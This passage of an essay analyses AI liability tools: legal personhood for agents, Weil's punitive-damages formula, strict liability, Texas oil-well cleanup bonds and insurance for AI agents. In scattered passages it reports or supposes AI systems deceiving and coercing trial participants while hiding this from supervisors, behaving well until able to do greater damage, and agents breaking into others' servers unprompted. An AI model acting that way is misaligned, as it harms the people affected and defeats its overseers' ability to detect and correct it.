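Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), object that people would use electronic persons to escape their own liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot that was legally responsible but had no money, so a victim who won in court would collect nothing.

The obvious remedy is to require every AI that is a legal person to hold a minimum amount of money or carry insurance. In the earlier example, the operator has $2 million and its agent could cause a $10 million loss. If the agent becomes a legal person with $1 million of its own and the operator is no longer liable, the victim can collect $1 million instead of $2 million, and the operator's money is protected. If the law requires the agent to have $10 million in funds or coverage, the victim can collect the full loss.

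If the operator has to supply the money and gets back whatever is left, it has $10 million at risk and will pay for the $100,000 safety check. This arrangement is effectively a bond, and it works whether or not the agent is a legal person. If the money truly belongs to the agent, the operator loses nothing more when a court takes it. Any extra care then has to come from the agent, so the doubts about how agents respond to penalties apply again.

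A minimum fund also affects rich and poor operators differently. A $10 million minimum would raise what a victim could collect from a small operator. But a company with billions whose agent did $500 million of damage would pay only $10 million. Lawmakers could prevent that by leaving the owner liable as well, but then making the agent a legal person would add nothing except the fund.

A high minimum would also shut out operators that ought to be in business, as Shavell pointed out in 2005. With the safety check, the agent in the example costs society $150,000 a year ($100,000 for the check and $50,000 in expected harm). It would be worth running if it brought in $300,000, but an operator with $2 million could not put up $10 million.

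Compulsory insurance spreads that cost, since the operator pays a yearly premium instead of finding the whole sum. For victims, it would answer most of the objection, up to the limit of the policy. It makes agents safer only if the insurer can see how careful each operator is and charges accordingly. Otherwise it can make them less safe, because an operator with full cover no longer risks even its own $2 million. An insurer can pay a victim without the agent being a legal person, as British motor insurers must when a car causes an accident while driving itself.

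### Agents without an owner

The case for legal personality is stronger when there is no owner to shield. Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that outlives its owner and another built from open-source code by contributors around the world, none of whom a victim could easily hold responsible. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to lawsuits and seizure without getting a vote or anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

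Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. Owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so the claimant sues the ship itself, and the court can sell it if nobody defends it. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

This would not require the agent to care about the penalty. Taking its money compensates the victim, and switching it off prevents further harm. But a ship is valuable and sits in one harbour, and arresting it often works because the owner wants it back. An abandoned agent may go unclaimed, and copies of it may be running elsewhere. An agent that earns just enough to pay for its servers will also have little for a court to take.

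The law may also need a new kind of legal person less than the example suggests. When an owner dies, their property normally passes to someone else, and that may include an agent's earnings. If the owner is unknown, a court can still order a hosting company to switch the agent off or a payment company to freeze its account. Lawmakers could go further and forbid hosting companies to run an agent unless it has a registered owner or a deposit large enough to cover likely claims. That would put the duty on a company that has assets and can be sued.

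## Punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

No deposit or insurance policy would cover the worst accidents an AI system might cause. If an AI system helped start a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, a developer with $50 billion would go bankrupt and the victims would recover at most 5% of their losses. Shavell's model applies to that developer as it does to the small operator with $2 million.

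In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts use smaller accidents to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes harm that the developer can pay for, and the same fault could easily have led to something far worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk as well as compensation for the harm. Weil would also add strict liability and compulsory insurance.

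### Which harms the plan covers

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes three kinds of harm that ordinary damages cannot deter. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, a lesser disaster could stop the courts from working, and a still smaller one could cost more than the developer and its insurers can pay.

Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. His paper sets the insurable limit at $1 trillion, but he would start lower and let developers prove they can buy more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face ordinary damages for harm up to that amount, and punitive damages for the risk of greater harm.

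### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim's punitive damages as

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged as of the time the developer trained or released the system.
- *CP* is the harm this victim suffered.
- *CT* is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause, allowing for how likely it was.
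- *EP* measures how closely this kind of accident is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the victim also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of the same measure over all the compensable accidents.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. The same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm to one company, and no other accident is likely. *CP* is then $50 million and *CT* is $500,000, so the first fraction is 100. The second is 1, because there is only one kind of accident. The punitive damages come to $10 billion. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying that sum, so its expected cost is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

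The formula also removes the reward for making the smaller accident less likely without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a patch halved the chance of the smaller accident but left the catastrophe just as likely, *CT* would halve and the damages would double to $20 billion, so the developer's expected payment would still be $100 million.

The second fraction matters when a model can fail in several ways. Suppose half the expected compensable harm comes from the model deceiving people, with an *EP* of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes, with an *EP* of 0.2. Deception would then account for about $83 million of the $100 million, so the developer would gain most by preventing it.

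*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives a hundredth of that expected loss, $20 million, in punitive damages, as well as $100,000 in compensation.

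This example divides *N* among the victims without accounting for how likely the accident was. Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but later treats it as the harm the system actually did. If the trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Restoring the full incentive would take damages of $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant.

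Sums like these would give victims a strong reason to sue. Hugging Face preferred to negotiate with OpenAI after the break-in, but it might have sued if billions had been at stake.

### Who estimates the chance of a catastrophe

In an American trial, the judge would decide whether punitive damages were available and the jury would set the amount, after hearing experts from both sides. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators examine particular routes to disaster. If there was a 5% chance that a model could design a dangerous virus, and a 0.2% chance that a model with that ability would do it, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the probabilities for the known routes would give a minimum for *N*. The jury would have to base its figure on what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, so it could not raise the figure just because an accident later happened.

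Expert estimates of such risks differ enormously. Weil told AXRP that juries need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He added that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

Jury awards that are right on average are not enough if the developer cannot pay the high ones. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or everything it has, an average of $5.5 billion. A regulator also needs a less precise estimate of the risk than a jury does. It can decide that a safety test is worth running whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but the punitive damages for those two risks would differ a hundredfold.

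### Malice and the constitutional limit

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer can cause a serious accident without either. There is also no precedent for basing these damages on a disaster that never happened, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He thinks state courts have the power to change both rules but could not drop the malice requirement for AI alone. He therefore thinks the change is more likely to come from a legislature.

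Current law may already allow punitive damages for the worst conduct. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

The size of the awards is a harder problem, because the due process clause of the US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and a legislature could not remove that limit as it could the malice requirement. In both examples above, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, whereas Tesla is contesting an award in which they are less than five times compensation. Weil points out, however, that some precedents support high multiples.

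### Whether the developer can pay, and whether a warning comes first

A few of the richest developers could pay $10 billion. One with $5 billion would pay half, so its expected cost would fall from $100 million to $50 million and it would again take too little care. Writing *q* for the chance of the smaller accident and *y* for the developer's assets, the most it can expect to pay is *q · y*. The full incentive therefore requires

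*q · y ≥ N*

If the smaller accident is less likely, the award must be larger, and the developer must be richer to pay it. If that accident were as unlikely as the catastrophe itself, at 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the plan would achieve nothing.

Weil would require developers to carry insurance for both training and releasing their systems, with coverage that increases with the systems' dangerous capabilities. A developer could not proceed without persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. The insurer would act as a check on executives who underestimate the danger.

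But insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay. If the insurer also thinks that no smaller accident will come first, it will charge little, however dangerous the system is. Weil concedes that his plan works badly when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, or when the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent large ones. The system in his clinical trial example revealed the danger while pursuing a limited goal. If a system instead behaved well until it could do far more damage, courts would have no smaller case to decide.

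### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already impose strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, the activity must not be in common use and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

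Eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability as an ultrahazardous activity. Developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are imperfect, so some danger remains however careful they are. Strict liability would spare juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like and stop companies from passing their costs on to the public. Porcaro suggests that a victim might recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the user running it. But courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property, and Porcaro accepts that covering stolen data would extend it beyond those harms.

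Ramakrishnan raises several objections to using the doctrine for AI. Courts seldom apply it to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to users. That objection would not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, since it was running the agents itself. Dangerous models may also become too widespread to count as uncommon. Weil has answered that training and deploying the most advanced models takes too much computing power to be in common use. His answer is stronger for training a model than for running an agent, which many ordinary businesses now do. A court would also have to decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough for the doctrine to apply. The ability to attack a power grid unaided presumably would, but the ability to find flaws in other people's code is a harder case because it is also useful for defence.

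Strict liability could also suppress useful services, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused while much of the benefit went to other people. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, users ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil would subsidize the benefits separately, but a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking the particular answers that might get it sued. This objection is convincing for information that people misuse, but much weaker for agents that break into a stranger's servers on their own initiative, because deterring those break-ins would not suppress a useful service.

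Other scholars would also choose the liability rule according to the kind of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some uses of AI and strict liability to others. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would base the choice on who can reduce and insure the risk that remains. An AI financial adviser, for example, can neither reduce nor insure the risk of a falling stock market.

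### Would negligence be enough?

A plaintiff suing for negligence must usually identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil compares this to a driver hitting a pedestrian, where courts ask how carefully the person drove, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to find no missing precaution if nobody yet knows how to prevent a certain kind of AI failure.

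Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan would also let a victim take the case to a jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness.

As in Shavell's model, negligence works better than strict liability when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion that can choose among three levels of precaution against a $200 billion catastrophe.

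| Spending on precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer spends $10 million on care. If a negligence rule treats $50 million as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million, because that frees it from liability and costs less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay for care and damages. Neither rule leads it to spend the $200 million that would be best for society, because spending another $190 million would save it at most $50 million in expected payments. Weil's punitive damages could supply the missing incentive, but only if a smaller accident were several times more likely than the catastrophe.

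### Fear of liability and what developers disclose

Hacking laws that make liability depend on knowledge discourage monitoring, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability of every kind discourages developers from investigating risks and telling others about them. An internal study can help a victim prove both that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Makers of toxic substances have had the same reason to avoid testing. This problem matters more in AI because regulators, courts and academics depend on developers for much of what they know about the newest models.

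The liability rule may even affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs can show who used it in a cyberattack. If it lets anyone download the model, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, so the developer is less likely to be held liable. Under negligence, a court might call releasing the model for download careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability lacks this deterrent.

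Weil's formula could make the problem worse, because the developer's own estimate might determine the damages. If the developer had estimated the chance of catastrophe in an internal memo at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a $10 billion award would become $100 billion. Weil partly addresses this by also counting what the developer should have known. But a victim would struggle to prove what a study would have found if nobody carried it out.

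OpenAI did not disclose most of its losses of control during testing, which is consistent with the objection. But fear of bad publicity would explain the nondisclosure equally well, and abolishing liability would not remove that fear.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm, report it or hire independent investigators. If a developer that hid a $10 million harm had a 1 in 5 chance of being caught, total damages would have to reach $50 million to remove the financial incentive to hide it. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough. The law should instead require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and give independent inspectors the power to check.

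### Liability after harm or rules before it

Ramakrishnan used to favour relying on tort law. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, he had concluded that such capabilities were emerging and that liability could not be the main safeguard.

Weil argued the opposite in August 2024, in reply to an earlier article that Ramakrishnan had co-written. In his view, nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so no regulator can write rules that would guarantee their safety. He argued that developers have most of the expertise and that strict liability would give them a financial incentive to discover new precautions, whereas a negligence rule or a regulator mostly enforces established ones. He accepts some regulation, provided it does not block lawsuits, and admits that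 liability does little about foreign developers, theft by hostile governments or political disinformation.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball doubts that companies respond to liability for extreme risks in the way Weil assumes. Managers tend to ignore such risks instead of spending money on them. For catastrophic risks, Ball suggests technical standards or a regulator, with protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Weil's insurance requirement partly addresses Ball's doubt, because managers cannot ignore a premium.

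The two approaches conflict less when a regulator requires information than when it sets safety rules. Even a regulator that doesn't know how to make a model safe can require developers to test for dangerous abilities and report the results. This would largely stop developers from choosing to remain ignorant of those abilities, and it would give juries better evidence for estimating *N*. Developers would still need a financial reason to act on the results.

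### What legislatures have adopted

No legislature appears to have adopted Weil's punitive damages or his insurance requirement. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would introduce a form of strict liability. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they would make a model's developer strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and no user or intermediary company intended it or could have anticipated it. The rule would not cover deliberate misuse, which avoids much of the objection about useful information. But Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that ordinary negligence was still the only tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers, which suggests that neither bill had become law.

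California's section 1714.46 removes one defence but does not create strict liability. The state's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act are closer to what Ramakrishnan wants. The European Union's new product rules come nearest to the strict liability Weil proposes, although they don't make the manufacturer pay extra for a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't.

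## Cleanup bonds for oil wells in Texas

A bond secures an operator's money before any harm occurs, whereas a court can take it only afterward, when there may be little left. Bonds for AI agents have no track record yet, but Texas imposed cleanup bonds on its whole oil and gas industry in 2002, and state records show what happened to the companies that had too little money to be deterred by a cleanup bill.

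### Why small producers could walk away

When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that oil, gas and dirty water do not leak into the soil and groundwater. The owner has to pay for this just as the well stops earning money, so a company with no other business may do better by closing down. The well then becomes an "orphan", with nobody left who can be made to plug it. According to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), supporters of reform counted over 16,000 abandoned wells in the state and said that plugging each one would cost Texas between $4,000 and $5,000. The money came from a fund of industry fees, so producers who plugged their own wells also paid for those who did not.

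Texas already asked for financial security, but a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond. According to the Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002), producers could also put off plugging an idle well indefinitely for another $100 a year. Companies sold ageing wells to others with lower costs, until the wells reached an owner with no money. The report also describes a few producers who bought idle wells only to strip and sell the equipment, then went out of business.

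A law passed in June 2001 closed most of these routes. Each producer had to post a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a single bond for all its wells: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 100 and $250,000 for more. A producer could also post cash or a bank's letter of credit instead of a bond. Until September 2004, it could instead pay a nonrefundable yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond.

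The single bond favoured larger companies. It was $50,000 for 100 wells, which would cost at least $400,000 to plug, and $25,000 for three wells, which would cost at most $15,000. A producer with a few shallow wells could post less by choosing the per-foot bond.

### What Boomhower measured

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, the economist Judson Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the effects of the change on about 10,000 producers. Each producer had to renew its licence once a year, in a month the state assigned, and had to post the bond at its first renewal after February 2002. For a year, therefore, some producers had bonds and others did not yet need them, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month. For other outcomes, he compared Texas before and after the change, and used Louisiana to check that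 a national trend was not responsible.

The figures below come from the study's *Online Appendix*. A lease is a tract of land with one or more wells.

| | Without the requirement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Leases of the smallest three-fifths changing hands in a year | 9.0% | 15.6% |
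| Leases of the largest fifth changing hands in a year | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Orphan wells left by departing producers | about 16 a month | about 3 a month |

The exit rate among the smallest producers jumped for one year and then fell to 8.4%, below the old rate. Many sold their assets before leaving, and sales clustered in the two months before a producer's bond was due. The best leases held by small companies were about three times as likely as usual to change hands. Output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% once they had bonds, but most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

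Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after Boomhower adjusted for the trend in Louisiana. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because about half of the records lacked the identifier needed to match them reliably to a company.

Texas's comptroller, Carole Keeton Rylander, had warned that the rules would drive small producers out of business and so leave more wells abandoned. Boomhower counts producers who quit instead of buying a bond in the "before" group, so if they abandoned many wells as they left, the comparison would exaggerate the later improvement. But a single bad year could not explain his result, because the drop is almost the same when he compares five years before with five years after.

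Boomhower estimates that one orphan well does about $120,000 in damage, with nine-tenths of that coming from the risk to groundwater. He warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. If the estimate is right, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would save about $19 million a year. A producers' group had forecast that the rules would cost the state $60 million a year in lost taxes, but that looks too high because much of the production simply changed owners.

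### More care, or fewer weak firms?

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) says both that practices improved and that many of the small drillers with the worst records left. Large drillers' violations hardly changed, as one would expect if they had always had enough to lose.

A rough calculation suggests that departures explain only part of the fall in violations. Violations per lease fell by about a third among the smaller four-fifths of producers. In the year of the change, about 7% of those producers left in addition to the usual departures. If these extra leavers were of typical size, they would have needed to break the rules at more than five times the average rate to account for the entire fall. That is possible for a few very bad companies but unlikely for the whole group, so some of the producers who stayed were probably taking more care.

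It is harder to tell how much of the fall in orphan wells was due to the bonds' incentives. Bonds gave producers a reason to plug their wells or find a buyer before they exited, but the companies most likely to leave wells unplugged had already gone by then, which would also have reduced the number of orphan wells.

The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* (2026). Plugging a well in Texas cost about $33,000 on average in 2023, so the $50,000 bond that the 2001 law accepted for up to 100 wells would pay to plug one well and part of another. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that, in the 15 states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas, the money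 set aside covered less than 2% of the projected $151.3 billion cleanup cost.

Owners also still transfer old wells to companies with fewer assets to lose. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman that tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had been transferred were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and those transferred to small firms were the least likely to be plugged. In an interview for Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommends requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, before there is a poorly funded buyer for it.

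### Who stands behind a bond

With a cash bond, the state already holds the producer's money. With a surety bond, a company called the surety guarantees payment for a fee and can try to recover anything it pays out from the producer. With a self-bond, the producer merely promises to pay and shows that it is financially sound.

| | Cash bond | Surety bond | Self-bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if the producer defaults | The producer | The surety, unless it recovers from the producer | The state, if the producer is bankrupt |
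| Who checks the producer | Nobody needs to, up to the amount held | The surety | The regulator, from the company's accounts |
| Cost to the producer | The whole sum is tied up | A yearly fee, and often collateral | Almost nothing |

Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety expects its customer to pay it back for any claim, so a solvent producer still has its own money at risk. The surety loses money only if the customer cannot repay it, which gives it a reason to turn away careless or financially fragile companies. Some sureties in Texas went further and refused to write a bond unless the producer put up the full amount in cash, so the producer needed as much cash as for a cash bond and also had to pay the surety's fee.

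They may have been too cautious. Between 1995 and mid-2002, Texas producers filed 2,833 bonds and forfeited two, for a total of $100,000. Either the sureties chose their customers well or the state seldom tried to collect. New Mexico has rarely pursued forfeitures, and bonds don't deter operators if the state never collects on them.

Coal mining shows what happens without a surety. American law lets states accept self-bonds, which are coal companies' own promises to pay for restoring mined land. As coal prices fell, three of the largest producers went bankrupt: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Wyoming alone held self-bonds of $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. The state had told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and must find another form of bond, but by then a company in Alpha's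 financial condition could hardly buy one. In the bankruptcies, Wyoming settled for priority claims of $61 million against Alpha and $75 million against Arch, about 15% of what each had promised.

The mines kept running after the companies reorganised, and conventional bonds replaced the self-bonds in Wyoming, so the state did not have to pay for the cleanup. It had still carried that risk for years without being paid for it. In terms of Shavell's model, a self-bond adds nothing to the assets *y* that the company can lose. It also fails when the state needs it, because the state needs the money only when the company has run out. A large AI company that offered its balance sheet as security would pose the same problem, particularly if the accident that created the claims also ruined the company.

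### How large a bond, and at what cost

The small AI operator from the earlier example has $2 million and could cause a $10 million loss. It will pay $100,000 a year for the safety check only if it has about $6.7 million at risk, so it would have to post a bond of about $4.7 million. If carrying a bond costs 3% of its value a year, this one would cost $140,000 a year. The check prevents $150,000 of expected harm a year for $100,000, a net gain of $50,000. Requiring the bond just to get the check would therefore leave society $90,000 a year worse off.

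Part of a surety's fee covers expected claims. That money goes to victims, so it isn't a real cost, but with the check in place it comes to only about $23,000 a year, and subtracting it doesn't change the answer. Neither does using a negligence rule, under which the operator would need $5 million at risk instead of $6.7 million and the bond would cost $90,000.

To see what would, write *k* for the yearly cost of the check, *d* for the amount by which it lowers the chance of a loss, and *r* for the yearly cost of carrying each dollar of bond. With *h* for the harm and *y* for the operator's assets, the smallest bond that works is *k/d − y*, and it is worth requiring for the sake of the check if

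*r · (k/d − y) < d · h − k*

| | Bond needed | Yearly cost of the bond | Net gain from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4.7 million | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss of $20 million instead of $10 million | $4.7 million | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss twice as likely (4%, or 1% with the check) | $1.3 million | $40,000 | $200,000 |

The same bond is more worthwhile when the possible loss is larger, and it breaks even at a loss of $16 million. A bond is also more worthwhile when the loss is more likely, because the check then prevents more harm and a smaller bond is enough to make the operator buy the check. Bonds therefore suit frequent, moderately large losses better than very rare ones.

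The yearly cost of holding a bond matters just as much. Texas producers' groups wanted the state to treat 3% or 4% of a bond's value as a reasonable yearly price, while the regulator set the limit at 12%. A cash deposit can cost more than it appears to. *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (Arscott, 2025), given on behalf of New Mexico's independent producers, puts the cost of tying up capital at 10% a year or more. It adds that a producer has to pay for the plugging while the state still holds its deposit. In the original example, the bond would be worth its cost only at a yearly price below about 1.1% of its value.

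The check is half of the case for a bond. The other half is that some harmful agents would shut down. The agent that earned $60,000 a year and did $200,000 of expected harm would do so at once, because the bond alone would cost more than it earns. Society would gain $140,000 a year, and nobody would have to carry a bond. Something similar happened to the weakest producers in Texas, and it may be the cheapest benefit of a bond requirement.

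### Bonds as a condition of certification

*Delegation Rights* proposes something similar for AI agents that act inside people's online accounts. Platforms could not turn away a certified agent merely for being software. Providers of high-risk agents, such as those that move money, might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. The proposal gives no amounts, but its requirements would be stricter for actions that are irreversible or could hurt third parties.

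Making the bond a condition of entry avoids Wyoming's predicament with Alpha, because a provider has to raise the money while it is still financially healthy. The amount would be much harder to set for agents than for wells. Plugging costs vary widely, from about $8,000 to over $1.1 million in one set of New Mexico wells, but depth and age explain part of the difference, and the state can base its estimates on thousands of past jobs. Nobody has comparable data on the cost of the damage an agent with access to a payment system might cause.

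The state can also easily tell when a producer has failed in its duty, because the well is still open, an inspector can drive to it, and the state knows who held the licence. It does not have to prove that anyone was careless or even that the well has leaked. By contrast, an AI agent's victim may not know that anything has happened, and the agent may have copies on servers in several countries. A bond that pays out only after a court has traced the harm and found fault guarantees that there will be money but leaves the victim with all the other difficulties of suing.

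A bond for agents would work more like one for wells if it secured a duty instead of paying for damage. A provider could forfeit it for failing to keep logs, letting an agent continue after the user withdrew permission, or going out of business without switching off its agents. An auditor could check for each of these failures, and the cost of fixing them is fairly predictable. A $100,000 bond would cost $3,000 a year at 3%. It would do little to prevent a $10 million loss directly, but it would help victims find out whose agent caused one.

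### Do bonds favour large firms?

In Texas, the extra departures were concentrated among the smallest producers, and large companies bought many of their leases. An editorial in the Abilene Reporter-News complained that some sureties ignored small producers' main asset, the oil still in the ground. A flat bond amount puts small producers at a further disadvantage. The federal government's minimum bond for all of a company's wells in one state is $500,000, regardless of how many wells it has, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

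Some of what small producers lost was an unfair advantage, since a company that expects to leave its cleanup to the state can outbid a careful one for the same well. But bonds, like a high minimum fund, can also shut out businesses that deserve to survive. Suppose the small operator's agent earned $250,000 a year, well above the $150,000 it costs society with the check. The bond would raise the operator's own expected costs to about $273,000, and the operator would close. A rival that ran the same agent no more safely could do so for $150,000 if it had $10 million of its own and was therefore excused from posting a bond.

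Regulators can reduce this problem by tying the bond to the risk. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many wells at risk of becoming orphans and smaller bonds from lower-risk companies, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). Sharp thresholds can undo the benefit. Under a proposal that Arscott opposed in New Mexico, a company with ten wells could see its bond jump from $400,000 to $1.5 million because one more of its wells had slowed down. For AI agents, the natural measure of risk is what an agent has permission to do. A small company whose agent can only read a product catalogue would then post little or no bond, and one whose agent can spend money could lower its bond by capping the amount.

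## Insurance for AI agents

The bond that would make the small operator run its safety check costs about $140,000 a year, far more than the $50,000 net gain from the check. Insurance can be cheaper because an insurer that covers many operators does not have to set aside $10 million for each one. But insurance also shifts the loss from the operator to the insurer, so it can make the operator either more or less careful.

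### How a premium can reward care

The operator has $2 million, and its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, or 0.5% if the operator runs the $100,000 check. A fair premium equals the expected claims, so full cover costs $200,000 without the check and $50,000 with it. (Real premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit.) An insurer that can see whether the operator runs the check can offer a $150,000 discount for running it, and an insured operator will spend $100,000 to get that discount.

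If the insurer cannot tell whether the operator runs the check, it has to charge the same premium either way. Running the check would then cost the operator $100,000 and save it nothing, so the insurer will expect the operator to skip the check and will charge $200,000.

| Operator's expected yearly cost | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Full cover, and the insurer verifies the check | $200,000 | $150,000 |
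| Full cover, and the insurer cannot verify it | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Full cover for $50,000, void if the operator skipped the check | $90,000 | $150,000 |

An insurer cannot get an operator this small to run the check just by making it a condition of the policy. Suppose the insurer charges $50,000 on that condition and refuses to pay if it discovers after an accident that the operator did not run the check. An operator that ignores the condition pays the premium and risks its own $2 million, for an average total cost of $90,000 a year. Complying costs $150,000. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurance does, fails for the same reason, because this operator can never pay more than $2 million. The insurer therefore has to inspect before the accident, and the inspection has to cost less than the $50,000 a year that society gains from the check.

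The table also shows why the operator would not choose to buy full cover. Uninsured, it expects to pay $40,000 a year, and even the cheapest full cover would add $110,000 to that. It might pay something extra to avoid bankruptcy, but probably not that much. A policy with a limit below $8 million would be cheaper, but the operator would still lose its own $2 million in a $10 million accident. If the policy paid at most $2 million, the check would cut the premium from $40,000 to $10,000 and the operator's own expected loss by another $30,000. The total saving of $60,000 is less than the $100,000 cost of the check. The saving matches that cost only when the policy pays up to about $4.7 million, the same amount as the bond this operator would need. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Such a law would make the check worth buying for this operator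 only if the law required at least $4.7 million of cover and the insurer could verify the check.

### Exclusions from general liability policies

American businesses commonly have a general liability policy, which pays when outsiders sue over injuries, damaged property or libel. Older policies seldom mentioned AI, so an insurer could have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for them, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in such policies. The report's main author, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for agents, so it has an interest in finding ordinary policies inadequate. Silent cover gives businesses no incentive to run their agents carefully, because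 the premium is the same however they run them.

Insurers are now removing it. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered three exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Claims Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

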